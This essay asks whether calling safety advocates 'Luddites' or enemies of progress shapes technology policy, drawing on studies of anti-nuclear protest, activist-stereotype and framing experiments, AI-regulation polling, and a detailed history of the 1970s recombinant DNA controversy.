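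People who call safety advocates enemies of progress usually don't argue that precautions will backfire. Hirschman called this the perversity argument, and noticed that opponents of a popular reform tend to make it after endorsing the reform's aim. Walter Olson used it when he argued that needless precautions raise air fares and put more people on the roads, where travel is more dangerous. Arguing this way grants that the other side wants to save lives, which critics don't do when they just call it anti-progress. Traffic statistics can also help settle whether Olson was right.

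The three arguments Hirschman described are sometimes right, and he did not claim otherwise. Sunstein considers them as objections to "nudges", such as reminders and default options, which steer people without forcing them. Research has found that some nudges do nothing and a few make matters worse, and Sunstein advises testing the objections. In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, Vermeule sorts arguments against precaution into Hirschman's categories and adds another, that it is better to deal with a harm after it appears. Wildavsky usually preferred that approach too. Vermeule wants regulators to weigh all the risks of acting and of not acting, which means considering all these objections.

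People can misuse Hirschman, too. If the nurse answers the manager's worry about lost time with "that's just the jeopardy thesis", nobody has measured the time. Jerry Muller titled his review of the book "Albert Hirschman's Rhetoric of Recrimination", as Hirschman (1993) recorded in *The Rhetoric of Reaction — Two Years Later*.

### Replies

But a critic can be insulted and still be wrong. Wynne names the MMR vaccine alongside GM crops as a case where people were reacting mainly to exaggerated and untrustworthy promotion by institutions. That may be true of many parents, but parents also had to decide whether the vaccine caused autism, and those who believed it did were mistaken, however they were treated. Winner's argument is a reason to include critics in the debate, though their claims may turn out to be bad.

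Like pain, public alarm can be a poor guide to how much harm is being done. In Bauer's book, Hans Mathias Kepplinger found that German newspapers paid more attention to nuclear power and biotechnology, and became more critical of them, while the actual damage went down. Dorothy Nelkin, writing on the United States in the same volume, found that information technology intruded more on people's privacy than biotechnology did but caused less public concern. Bauer accepted that resistance is likely to do some harm but called this secondary, which seems to be a choice about what to study first rather than a finding.

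The sociologist Ian Welsh, reviewing the book in Times Higher Education's *Appeasing the Luddites* (1996), wrote that the pain analogy "lacks elasticity". He objected that by concentrating on effects, the book neglected why people resist, which may have to do with trust. (The headline suggests that the label is hard to get rid of, even above a review of a book that tries to rehabilitate resistance.)

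The analogy has another weakness. When I break my ankle, I feel the pain and can stop walking. With a technology, the people at risk may live next to the factory while the people who can change it work at head office. The company may see protest only as an expense, and may profit from ignoring it. This weakens Bauer's theory that resistance corrects mistakes, but it helps explain why a company might find the label useful.

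Critics of technology use labels too. People who call a food "Frankenfood" suggest that it is monstrous without saying what it does to anyone who eats it. Calling a scientist an "industry shill" changes the subject from what the scientist said to who paid for the research. Winner, in an essay against labels, calls people on the other side "zealots" and their advice "mere boosterism".

Even "deficit model" may be a label of this sort. Nerlich (2017) looked for the model in the Royal Society's 1985 report on public understanding of science, which is usually blamed for it, and found no denigration of the public. The earliest discussion of the model that Nerlich cites is in a 1988 article that Wynne co-wrote, which mentions the report but doesn't quote it. Wynne, however, reads the report as assuming that no rational and informed person could disagree with what science endorsed. Wynne (2008)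 also complained that several well-known discussions of his own critique had misunderstood it.

A defender of Winner could say that labels do more damage when they come from the people who choose the committee. That seems right, but it is an argument about power, and campaigners sometimes have power too. Hirschman advised reformers to give up some of their own favourite arguments, starting with the claim that disaster will follow unless they get their way. He also warned them against being too quick to call a choice between two good things false, because most reforms involve giving something up. Safety advocates who insist that safety and innovation never conflict make it easier for opponents to dismiss them.

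### What a real case would have to show

The label took the place of argument in a dispute only if the people it was applied to wanted the technology made safer and their specific claims went unanswered. If they wanted the technology abolished, their critics were at least right to call them opponents of it. A harsh or mistaken answer still counts as an answer. Suppose a nurse warns that a keypad is unsafe and is called a technophobe. If engineers then test the keypad and publish the results, the insult was rude, but the nurse's claim was answered.

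Carson's case meets only half of this standard, since she was not asking for a total ban, but White-Stevens and others did answer her claims. The early nuclear disputes seem to fit it better, because Wynne says that the authorities refused to address questions about waste and weapons. To test his account, a historian would have to list what the critics asked and search the hearings, regulators' files and journals for replies. The historian would also have to date the replies, since an answer that came after the plant was built would have been of little use to the people who asked.

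## The case that the charge changes little, and the experiments that test it

Even if a charge is unfair and takes the place of argument, it may make no difference to what happens. On the third view, governments build or abandon a technology because of its cost, its accident record and how their political systems work, and name-calling has little effect. Someone who holds this view can agree that Rachel Carson's critics treated her badly and point out that the American government banned most uses of DDT anyway.

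Much of the evidence for this view comes from political scientists who studied nuclear power. In the 1970s people in many rich democracies protested against reactors for similar reasons, but with very different results. By the late 1980s Austria had a finished reactor that it had never switched on, while France had two and a half times the nuclear capacity it had ordered or started building by 1974.

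### Strong movements and open states

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He thought a movement's success depended heavily on the state it faced, including how easily opponents could get a hearing and how well the government could carry out its decisions.

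| | Government carries out its policies effectively | Government struggles to carry out its policies |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents can get a hearing | Sweden | United States |
| Opponents are largely shut out | France | West Germany |

In this theory, access affects what opponents do. They lobby, sue and campaign in elections if they can get a hearing, and are more likely to occupy building sites if they can't. The government's effectiveness affects what they achieve. An effective government can change its policy if it listens to them, or go on building reactors if it doesn't. If the government is less effective, opponents may delay its plans for years without persuading it to drop them.

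So a large movement can fail in one country while a smaller one succeeds in another. The theory does not include the names critics give protesters as a factor.

Sweden shows that access does not guarantee success. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* attributes the Social Democrats' loss of power in 1976 to the nuclear issue, but the centre-right coalition that replaced them soon approved a new plant. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the Social Democrats called a referendum. The option they shared with the Liberals, which included six more reactors, won by one percentage point. The vote also committed Sweden to giving up nuclear power in the long term.

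### Sixteen countries

The German sociologist Dieter Rucht tested the simpler idea that stronger protest leads to fewer reactors. In a chapter of Bauer's *Resistance to New Technology* (1995), he scored 16 countries on how many people protested and how disruptive they were, using earlier studies and his own newspaper archive. He compared the scores with another researcher's figures for the nuclear capacity each country had under construction or on order in 1974 and the capacity it had in 1988.

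| Protest score | Ended with less than planned | As planned | Ended with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | Switzerland (−48%), United States (−57%), Netherlands (−86%), Austria (−100%), Denmark (−100%) | West Germany | Japan (+89%), France (+150%) |
| 1 or 2 | Italy (−100%), Norway (−100%) | Spain, Great Britain | Sweden (+32%), Finland (+50%) |
| 0 | none | none | Canada (+66%), Belgium (+324%) |

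Rucht called the pattern inconsistent and concluded that strong resistance does not necessarily hinder nuclear power. West Germany had the strongest protests and still built everything it had planned, while Italy gave up nuclear power with hardly any protest. Still, countries with strong protests fell well short of their plans more often. Five of the eight did, compared with two of the six with weak protests. Sixteen countries are too few to rule out chance as the cause of that difference, and the scores are rough estimates.

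The end date also matters because protesters may be unable to stop a half-built reactor but able to stop the next one, and West Germany had dropped its plans to expand nuclear power. Rucht expected that by 2010 most countries would fit the idea that protest works, with France and Japan still exceptions. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a later comparative study, similarly concluded that neither a critical public nor large protests are enough to change nuclear policy.

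To explain the differences, Rucht drew on a study of eight Western European countries. In the mid-1970s, economic factors such as a country's energy resources and its nuclear industry explained much of the variation. They explained the late 1980s poorly, after opponents had made nuclear power a political issue. By then it mattered more whether opponents had access to decisions and whether the government was united enough to make and carry out a policy. The researchers could explain Sweden only after adding a third group of causes, including disagreement among leaders, referendums and chance events.

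This account is messier than saying that accidents, costs and institutions determine the outcome. Rucht doubted, for example, that Three Mile Island was decisive, because nuclear power had already become a bad investment in the United States. He thought the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 changed policy in few countries, since most had already settled theirs.

Protest can also affect costs. Opponents who go to court can delay a plant until it is too expensive to finish. The costly safety standards they won in one country, such as better emergency cooling, could also spread, because campaigners elsewhere could cite that country as an example. If a company cancels a reactor because of its cost, protesters may have caused part of that cost.

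The type of technology also affects how people resist it. Bauer observed that a country mostly has to accept or reject nuclear power, while people can use a computer for some tasks and refuse it for others. Many small choices spread resistance out and may keep it from becoming a movement. That would help explain why people who disliked computers rarely marched against them.

### Did anyone measure the insults?

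None of these explanations includes the anti-progress label, but a study cannot show that the label had no effect without measuring it.

In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Felix Kolb also argued that earlier researchers had overrated political institutions, because they regularly left out public opinion and conflict among elites. In his study of 18 countries, what the movements achieved depended partly on public opinion, elite conflict, institutions and how realistic their goals were. Preventing a first reactor, for instance, was easier than closing a working one. In an earlier comparison, *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, Rucht also called the idea of political opportunity too simplistic in its existing form.

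If public opinion and elites matter, a label could matter by influencing them. Ministers might find it easier to stay united against people they regard as cranks. But Rucht gives a reason to doubt that this was decisive. He writes that in various countries, governments and the nuclear lobby answered the critics with campaigns that mostly didn't take their arguments seriously. If critics were dismissed about as much in countries that built reactors as in countries that gave them up, the dismissal can't explain the difference. We would need to know how much of it there was in each country to be sure.

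### Experiments on activists

Unlike historical cases, experiments can isolate the effect of a description. Researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a text, then ask what they think. Several teams have tested descriptions of activists this way, but not descriptions of people as enemies of progress.

Nadia Bashir and colleagues at the University of Toronto published a five-part study of stereotypes in 2013. According to Faunalytics' *The Ironic Impact of Activists*, negative stereotypes of environmentalists and feminists made participants less willing to associate with them and to follow their recommendations. Jezebel's *Nobody Likes Feminists or Environmentalists* quotes one comparison, in which participants were less inclined to adopt green habits when a "typical" environmentalist recommended them than when an "atypical" one did, or when the advice came with no such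 description. So the stereotype made the advice less persuasive, and the atypical environmentalist's appeal does not explain the whole difference.

The researchers concluded that "seemingly zealous dedication to a social cause may backfire", as quoted by The Psychologist. But they asked people about their own behaviour, and someone who won't take recycling tips from an annoying activist might still vote for a recycling law. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, also noted in an account of research from 2023 that some stereotypes of activists are positive.

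Other experiments varied what activists did. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six for *The activist's dilemma*, with 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology website Psyciencia. They described movements that used either milder protests or more extreme ones, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. People supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme, whether it campaigned for animal rights or against abortion. In five of the six experiments, extreme protests also reduced support for the movement's main cause. The effect was largely independent of participants' politics.

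These experiments show how people react to extreme behaviour. Most safety advocates don't behave this way; the scientists who questioned gene splicing, for example, published a letter. The results apply to such advocates only if critics can persuade people to see them as extremists.

The most relevant experiments are probably the two in Simpson, Willer and Feinberg's *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They had 2,772 participants in total and varied a group's aims separately from its tactics. In the first, some participants read about an invented group that wanted better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating, while others read about one that wanted to end all use of animals for food. The anti-progress label blurs a similar difference between reform and abolition.

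Average support was 4.46 for the group that wanted reform and 2.53 for the group that wanted abolition. The gap is about 1.1 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), which is very large for an experiment of this kind. Tactics mattered less. Support fell from 3.94 to 2.99, or about half a standard deviation, when the activists blocked traffic and threw animal blood instead of marching peacefully. So a reformer could lose a lot of support if people believed a critic who said the reformer secretly wanted abolition. But the participants learned the group's aims from the researchers, whom they had no reason to doubt, and people might be more sceptical of an opponent.

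Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. Support for this group was slightly higher when the first group had used radical tactics, averaging 5.25, than when the first group had used peaceful ones, averaging 5.01. If extremists discredited everyone on their side, it should have been lower. In the second experiment, on climate activists, the averages were 73.15 and 69.31 on a different scale. Both differences are small, about 0.14 of a standard deviation. The first group's aims made no significant difference to support for the moderates.

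People in these experiments could see that the two groups were separate. The moderates may also have looked especially reasonable because people read about them straight after the radicals. Simpson and colleagues suggest that the benefit could shrink, or even become a loss, if opponents convinced the public that the groups were really one, but they left that for future research. Someone who calls every safety advocate a Luddite is doing roughly what those opponents would do.

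### Frames, facts and AI

In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies* (2011), James Druckman and Toby Bolsen asked people about genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, a material few had heard of. Adding facts to an argument about these technologies made it little more persuasive, and once people had formed an opinion, they interpreted new facts to suit it. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to answer a slogan with a scientific report, but the study tested arguments about technologies rather than labels for their critics.

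No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 tests the effect of calling an AI safety advocate a "doomer" or a "Luddite", though researchers have tested other wording.

Positive messages about a technology can reduce support for regulating it, even when they don't insult its critics. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans different messages about AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for technology that uses AI.

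When researchers ask people to choose between safety and innovation, however, people tend to choose safety. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between packages of rules whose features varied at random. On average, respondents in every country preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, and this preference was strong whatever the AI was used for. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of Americans that paired most policies with the strongest objection to them and asked several questions in more than one way. Support for oversight persisted across the wordings. These results suggest that people don't stop supporting safety rules as soon as they hear a case against them, though ridicule may affect them differently from a reasoned objection.

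Advocates have also tested their own frames. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* combined focus groups with a survey of 2,774 British adults. The only frame that appealed to both Green voters and those of Reform, a right-wing populist party, presented regulation as "reining in billionaire tech power". Most Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business alternative. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) found that one story worked with both conservatives and liberals in focus groups in July and August 2026. It started with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, before moving on to catastrophe. Focus groups are good for finding a promising message, but they are too small to measure how much it would change opinion in a country.

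Dramatic warnings may not accomplish much either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that there is little strong evidence that prominent warnings about AI have made the public more interested in regulating it. If so, critics who ridicule the warnings may be opposing something that already had little effect.

An experiment on the label would be easy to design. Everyone would read the same safety advocate's proposal, such as a rule that companies must test a powerful model before releasing it. One group would read only the proposal. A second would also read that the tests would cost too much, and a third would instead read that the advocate was a doomer who hated progress. Comparing the second and third groups would help separate the effect of the insult from the effect of hearing any criticism. A fourth group could read the insult and the advocate's reply. The researchers would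 ask participants for their opinions of the advocate and the proposal separately, and ask again a month later.

### From a survey to a law

Even a clear result would not show that labels change laws. Participants read what researchers give them and answer a few minutes later. Outside the laboratory, most people never see the message, and many who do forget it before anyone votes.

Suppose that reading the charge lowers support for an AI rule from 62 to 58 per cent. If only a quarter of voters read it, overall support falls by one point. If half the effect then wears off, the remaining half point would hardly matter to a rule with a comfortable majority.

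But the charge could decide a close vote. In 1978, 50.4 per cent of Austrian voters opposed opening the country's only reactor, so the reactor would have opened if one voter in 200 had switched sides. If Kitschelt is right that institutions are important, the charge should matter most where they let a few votes decide the outcome.

An experiment can also miss an effect by controlling who sees what. James Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, points out that everyone in the protest experiments saw a protest, whether moderate or extreme. In reality, extreme protests usually get much more coverage. A protest could put off many who hear about it and still help its cause by making more people think about the issue. Similarly, calling an obscure researcher a doomer might make the researcher famous.

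People who hear only one frame, such as the benefits of AI for medicine, have that one consideration in mind when they answer. In a public dispute they are likely to hear about the dangers as well, and may fall back on the views they already had. Competing frames therefore tend to cancel out, though not necessarily completely, because one may be more convincing or reach more people. Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) that the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it. Repeating a weak insult may therefore add little to its effect.

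Lawmaking takes years and involves committees, lobbyists and courts, so a rule can fail even when most voters want it. That is a reason to doubt that insults meant to sway the public matter much. But if a dozen legislators on the relevant committee decide that safety advocates are cranks, a rule may fail without any change in public opinion, and surveys of the public would miss the effect. Langdon Winner's complaint that labels keep critics out of policy debates is about people like these legislators.

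### Telling the three views apart

To see which view fits a real dispute, a historian could start with the order of events. If critics called advocates Luddites only after a government had rejected the advocates' proposal, the label didn't cause the rejection. Rucht doubted the importance of Three Mile Island on similar grounds. If the label takes the place of argument, the insult should come first, followed by hearings where nobody addresses the advocates' claims, and then a weaker rule or none. If the charge is deserved, good evidence that the technology is safe should come first, and advocates should then continue their campaign anyway and succeed in delaying the technology. If the charge changes little, the decision should follow a change in costs, an accident or an election, regardless of what people have been calling each other.

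The historian could then read what legislators said. If those who voted against a rule called its supporters enemies of progress and never mentioned the supporters' evidence, that would support Winner. But legislators can repeat an insult to justify a decision they made for other reasons, such as jobs in their district. The historian could therefore compare legislators from the same party and similar districts. If those who repeated the charge voted like those who didn't, it probably made little difference. Finding no trace of the charge in the debates would be stronger evidence against its importance than finding it would be in favour, although legislators may repeat it in unrecorded conversations.

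The best test would compare similar places, such as two neighbouring states with the same technology, similar costs and equally open legislatures. If newspapers in only one of them called safety advocates Luddites, and that state adopted weaker rules, the label would be a plausible cause.

Such comparisons can mislead because critics have little reason to attack a campaign that nobody has heard of, and good reason to attack one that is about to win. The most insulted advocates might therefore also be the most successful, even if every insult reduced their support. To avoid this mistake, a historian would have to compare places where the advocates were about equally strong before the insults began.

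## Recombinant DNA: scientists accuse scientists

Some biologists asked for caution in recombinant DNA research, and other biologists insulted them for it. The critics of the research included a Nobel laureate and the head of biology at the California Institute of Technology, so they were harder than usual to dismiss as ignorant of science, though some of their colleagues tried. In the spring of 1977 Congress seemed likely to pass a law controlling the research, but it never did, so this is a good case for asking whether insults can help defeat a safety law.

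### The pause

Biologists join DNA from different species with enzymes that cut the molecule at particular points and leave "sticky" ends, so that a piece from one organism will attach to a piece from another. They then put the hybrid DNA into a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides. In 1973 and 1974, biologists worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, or genes for antibiotic resistance, might infect someone in the laboratory and spread outside it. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and this heightened the fear of an epidemic, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

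The first objection came in 1971, after Janet Mertz, a student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course about a plan to put a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, was dismayed. Berg was indignant but dropped the plan, as Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had made the technique easy enough for almost any laboratory, and strangers were telephoning Berg for materials to do what he called "some kind of horror experiment". When he asked them about the dangers, he found they hadn't considered any.

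In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most likely to produce toxic, cancer-causing or antibiotic-resistant organisms. They suspected these experiments could be dangerous but had no evidence of harm. Laboratories around the world complied.

Francis Black of Yale had already argued against precautions at a smaller meeting in 1973. He said that safety measures would use up grant money and delay the control of cancer, so "it behooves us to accept some risk", as quoted in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Black was arguing that delay has hidden victims, and he did so without insulting anybody.

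### Asilomar and the guidelines

In February 1975 more than 140 scientists met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to end the pause. They were concerned for the public, but Berg later wrote that they had also "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology" (quoted in *Trust in Science*).

Watson wanted the pause lifted whether or not the meeting agreed on any rules. In Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”*, the science journalist Victor McElheny names only one other person who spoke against regulation, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. On the last evening, lawyers told the scientists that they could be personally liable for an accident. One of the lawyers, Alex Capron, added that weighing the risks of experiments against their benefits was "a social decision",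 which this audience was not competent to make. Berg and the other organisers worked through the night, and by morning they had a proposal that nearly everyone accepted.

The proposal required stronger containment for riskier experiments. Physical containment ranged from little more than an ordinary laboratory at the lowest level, later called P1, to airlocks, showers and a change of clothes at P4. Biological containment meant breeding strains of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside the test tube.

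The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for most of the research, turned the proposal into detailed guidelines and issued them on 23 June 1976. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, preferred guidelines to a law because he could revise them as evidence came in. But they applied only to government-funded scientists, so a drug company could ignore them. Most of the people who wrote them were also scientists. David Hogness of Stanford, who led the subcommittee that drafted them, was himself putting random fragments of fruit-fly DNA into bacteria. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said this was like "having the chairman of General Motors write the specifications for safety belts".

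### "Kooks" and "incompetents"

Watson, who had shared a Nobel prize for discovering the structure of DNA, made the best-known attacks on the critics. In April 1977 Time's *Doomsday* reported that he had called them "kooks", "shits" and "incompetents". His targets included George Wald, a Harvard biologist who had also won a Nobel prize. Watson had himself signed the 1974 letter, but by the time of Asilomar he thought he had been a "jackass" to do so. He later called the pause "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of", and in 1978 he wrote *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly*.

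None of these words quite means "anti-progress". Calling someone a kook criticises their judgement, and a kook can still favour technology. Bernard Davis, a microbiologist at Harvard Medical School, came closer when he told Time that people who warned of an "Andromeda strain", the deadly microbe of a popular thriller, were "either hysterics or are trying to wreck a whole new field of research". But he was still accusing them of hostility to only one field. The phrase "environmental doomsayers" appeared in Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, which opened with a list of expected benefits ending in a cure for cancer.

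Davis made the full charge in "Fear of Progress in Biology", an essay in *Storm over Biology* (Davis, 1986). In it he wrote of an "antiscience movement" and said that the reaction to recombinant DNA seemed in retrospect "close to hysteria". He also argued his case, giving seven scientific reasons for thinking the danger small. He conceded that the original concern was legitimate in principle, and wanted the wider community to help make policy once experts had assessed the risks. The essay cites a speech from April 1979, when the federal bills had already failed, so the essay can't have helped to defeat them.

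The critics' demands varied widely. Erwin Chargaff, a retired biochemist whose discoveries about DNA had helped Watson to find its structure, asked whether scientists had the right to "counteract, irreversibly, the evolutionary wisdom of millions of years", a question no laboratory test could settle. Cohen replied that evolutionary wisdom had given us smallpox and bubonic plague. But Chargaff also objected to the NIH regulating research it funded, and Congress could have met that objection by giving the job to another agency.

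Robert Sinsheimer, head of biology at Caltech, feared the results of crossing what he saw as a natural barrier between species, and in one letter he asked for a thoughtful rewriting of the guidelines. Ruth Hubbard, a Harvard biologist, worried that visitors might catch something at a laboratory the university planned to build. Wald went further and supported efforts to ban the research at Harvard and MIT. He thought society would do more about cancer by removing carcinogens from the environment.

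King belonged to Science for the People, a left-wing group that grew out of protests against the Vietnam War. In *Current Opinion* (1976), the group's Boston members called for an immediate halt to all work that combined genes from organisms not known to exchange them naturally. The halt was to last until there were democratic procedures for deciding about the research, a new assessment of the risks, and alternative techniques, such as isolating genes outside living cells. The last condition shows that they wanted biologists to keep studying genes. But they did not explain who would judge whether the procedures were democratic enough, so the moratorium might never have ended.

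Other critics wanted no gene splicing at all. Ethan Signer, another MIT biologist, said on television that the issue was "whether we should do this stuff in the first place". In March 1977, when the National Academy of Sciences held a public forum in Washington, several organisations issued a joint statement against all recombinant DNA research, and members of Jeremy Rifkin's People's Business Commission unfurled a banner quoting Hitler. These people could accurately be called opponents of gene splicing, but it would have been odd to call all the speakers on their side anti-science, since one of them, Beckwith, had spent 12 years doing research in bacterial genetics (Beckwith 1977, *Recombinant DNA*).

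Some critics fell silent. Ursula Goodenough, an associate professor of biology at Harvard, dropped out of the controversy. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) quoted her as saying, "I didn't want to lay my head on this particular block," and she added that all of them had felt very pressured. Time reported that old associates were no longer speaking to each other. Nicholas Wade's *Gene Splicing* (1977), published in *Science* in February, was subtitled "Critics of Research Get More Brickbats than Bouquets".

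This is better evidence for Langdon Winner's view than his own example of the panel on school computers, because here we know that somebody withdrew and why. It is still unclear how much the insults contributed. A member of the NIH committee said of young molecular geneticists and the new technique, "You're dead if you don't do it." A junior professor might well avoid offending senior colleagues whose careers depended on the research, even if those colleagues were polite.

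### A lay board in Cambridge

Scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, had to make their case to people who couldn't be pressured in this way. Early in 1976 Harvard announced a meeting about a new P3 laboratory in a local paper's classified ads, without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. In June another paper put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings.

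The first hearing was on 23 June, the day the NIH issued its guidelines. School students sang "This Land Is Your Land", and one city official came dressed as the American flag. According to a transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations. He also talked about Frankenstein. But some of his questions were good. He asked whether the experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory in the countryside than in a P3 laboratory in one of the most densely populated cities in the country, and what would happen if something got into the sewers.

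In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, and later extended the moratorium. The city manager then appointed a review board of residents with no stake in the research, including a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a saleswoman. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. They toured the laboratories and staged a debate between Wald and David Baltimore, an MIT virologist who had signed the 1974 letter. In January 1977 they decided unanimously that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

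The main additions were health monitoring for laboratory workers and a city committee to oversee the research. The city also prohibited experiments that needed P4 containment. When the council met in February, Vellucci proposed banning the research altogether, but the proposal failed. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported the next day that he then joined a unanimous vote for the board's rules and filed an affidavit to record his opposition.

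The board had not simply taken the scientists' word for it. Sheldon Krimsky, a board member and later a historian of the dispute, complained that many claims of safety "did not rest on hard empirical data". *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article in the magazine of Science for the People, reports his comments. Krimsky was sympathetic to that group, but he still voted to let the research continue. The board could ask Wald what he thought might go wrong and then ask Baltimore whether Wald was right, so its members didn't have to decide whether Wald was a kook.

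All this took seven months and disrupted some scientists' work. Workers in a Harvard laboratory said that without the moratorium they could have pursued a discovery that researchers at the University of California made in the spring of 1977. Even after the vote, Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until the university finished its own P3 laboratory. Baltimore complained to MIT that Cambridge had forbidden research that the NIH would allow. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote in a letter quoted in *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025).

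### Why Congress passed nothing

Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills on recombinant DNA. The most ambitious came from Senator Edward Kennedy, who wanted a national commission of 11 people, most of them not scientists, to license laboratories. Representative Paul Rogers's milder House bill left most enforcement to local committees.

At first, events in Cambridge made some biologists keener on a federal law, because they feared that every university town would write its own rules. They and the drug companies wanted pre-emption, meaning that the federal law would override state and local ones. But Kennedy's bill let towns set stricter rules than the federal government's, and during 1977 many biologists turned against it. In June, most of those at a research conference signed a letter to *Science* opposing the legislation; Reason put the number at 137. According to Park and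 Thacher, the signers also said that the earlier warnings, including their own, had been exaggerated.

Berg told Congress that laws governing the content and methods of research would "discourage and disillusion young scientists from entering this field". The president of the National Academy of Sciences warned that if regulation went far enough, "science could be shattered". Both are jeopardy arguments of the kind Albert Hirschman described, claiming that regulation would endanger progress. But they were about the bills, and a senator could ask how long a licence would take or what an inspector might confiscate. Baltimore's *Limiting science* (1978) made a calmer version of the case, defending the traditional arrangement that lets scientists choose the direction of their own work. Like the other two arguments, it did not depend on the critics being kooks.

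The biologists' lobbying had some effect. The New York legislature passed a restrictive bill in 1977, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it as a threat to academic freedom after what Xconomy calls "furious lobbying" by Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University and others. The legislature passed another bill the next year. In a July 1978 letter (Rockefeller University, 1978), the university's new president urged Carey to veto this one too, but New York still got a law. It remains in the state's statutes, and the New York State Senate's *Section 3220 Findings* refers to possible "significant risks to public health". However, the New York State Department of Health had to revise its rules whenever the NIH revised the guidelines, so the state had given up much of its independence.

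In Washington, Kennedy put off action on his bill in September 1977 and then withdrew his support for it. The Harvard Crimson credited a campaign in which scientists had "barraged the press and Congress" with evidence of safety. Some of this evidence was new. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had earlier urged caution, now thought that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to be dangerous. Biologists were also finding that bacteria swap DNA between species in nature, which made the hybrids look less novel. Nobody had fallen ill in several years of work.

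The last point was weaker than it seemed, because scientists had been avoiding the experiments they thought most dangerous. King complained in 1978 that the NIH had no programme for measuring the risks but was preparing to relax its guidelines. Davis's most striking evidence came from a test in which researchers put the DNA of a tumour virus into bacteria and found that it was over a million times less infectious to animals than the natural virus. They published the result in 1979, too late to influence Kennedy.

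Susan Wright, who had led the opposition at the University of Michigan, later wrote *Molecular Politics*, a history of the dispute that treats biomedical research as an "affected industry" with its own interest in avoiding regulation. Specialists who met in 1977 agreed that the laboratory strain would not turn into an epidemic germ, but they were less sure that its new genes could never pass to hardier bacteria. Wright thought the scientists had made their agreement sound broader than it was. She and Krimsky had taken part in the dispute on the cautious side and Davis on the other, so none of the three is neutral.

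The House was still interested in legislation in June 1978, which suggests that the evidence of safety had not persuaded Congress. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that month that a bill had come out of committee and that the full House was expected to consider it soon. Harvard was lobbying for it. With two other universities, it had formed "Friends of DNA", which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. The group wanted a federal law strong enough to overrule places like Cambridge. Harvard had dropped its support for an earlier version when an amendment weakened the pre-emption clause. Harley Staggers, the chairman of the House committee, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement, and Rogers answered with another bill.

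Kennedy wouldn't accept strong pre-emption, and Senate aides doubted that any bill could pass without it. In McElheny's account, the legislation died in the House committee, partly because the committee and subcommittee chairmen disliked each other. The National Library of Medicine also blames divisions in Congress. Biologists were therefore only partly responsible for the failure of federal regulation. They helped to defeat Kennedy's version, but by 1978 the most active university lobby was asking for a law.

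The insults could still have played a part, since they came before Kennedy's retreat and may have kept some critics quiet. Wald told Chira that some Harvard professors believed in the public's right to check the research but said nothing while the university lobbied for pre-emption. If such people feared being called kooks, Congress heard from fewer critics than it should have. But nobody has counted them, and their silence may have had more to do with grants and tenure. I think the insults mattered much less than the lobbying, the evidence about *E. coli* and the quarrel over pre-emption, which would have happened anyway.

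### Fifty years later

Watson was probably right that the danger was overblown. No epidemic came out of the research in the following decades, and the NIH soon loosened its rules. But even if the people who had asked for the pause misjudged the risk in 1974, they were not enemies of progress. They changed their minds when new evidence came in. In February 1978 Berg drafted a new letter reporting that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm. By the start of 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the earliest to urge caution, worried that the NIH was relaxing the guidelines too slowly.

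Asilomar and the guidelines may not have delayed the research much. In a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters estimated the delay at two or three years at most. Walters had served on the NIH's advisory committee and admired it, so his estimate may be too low.

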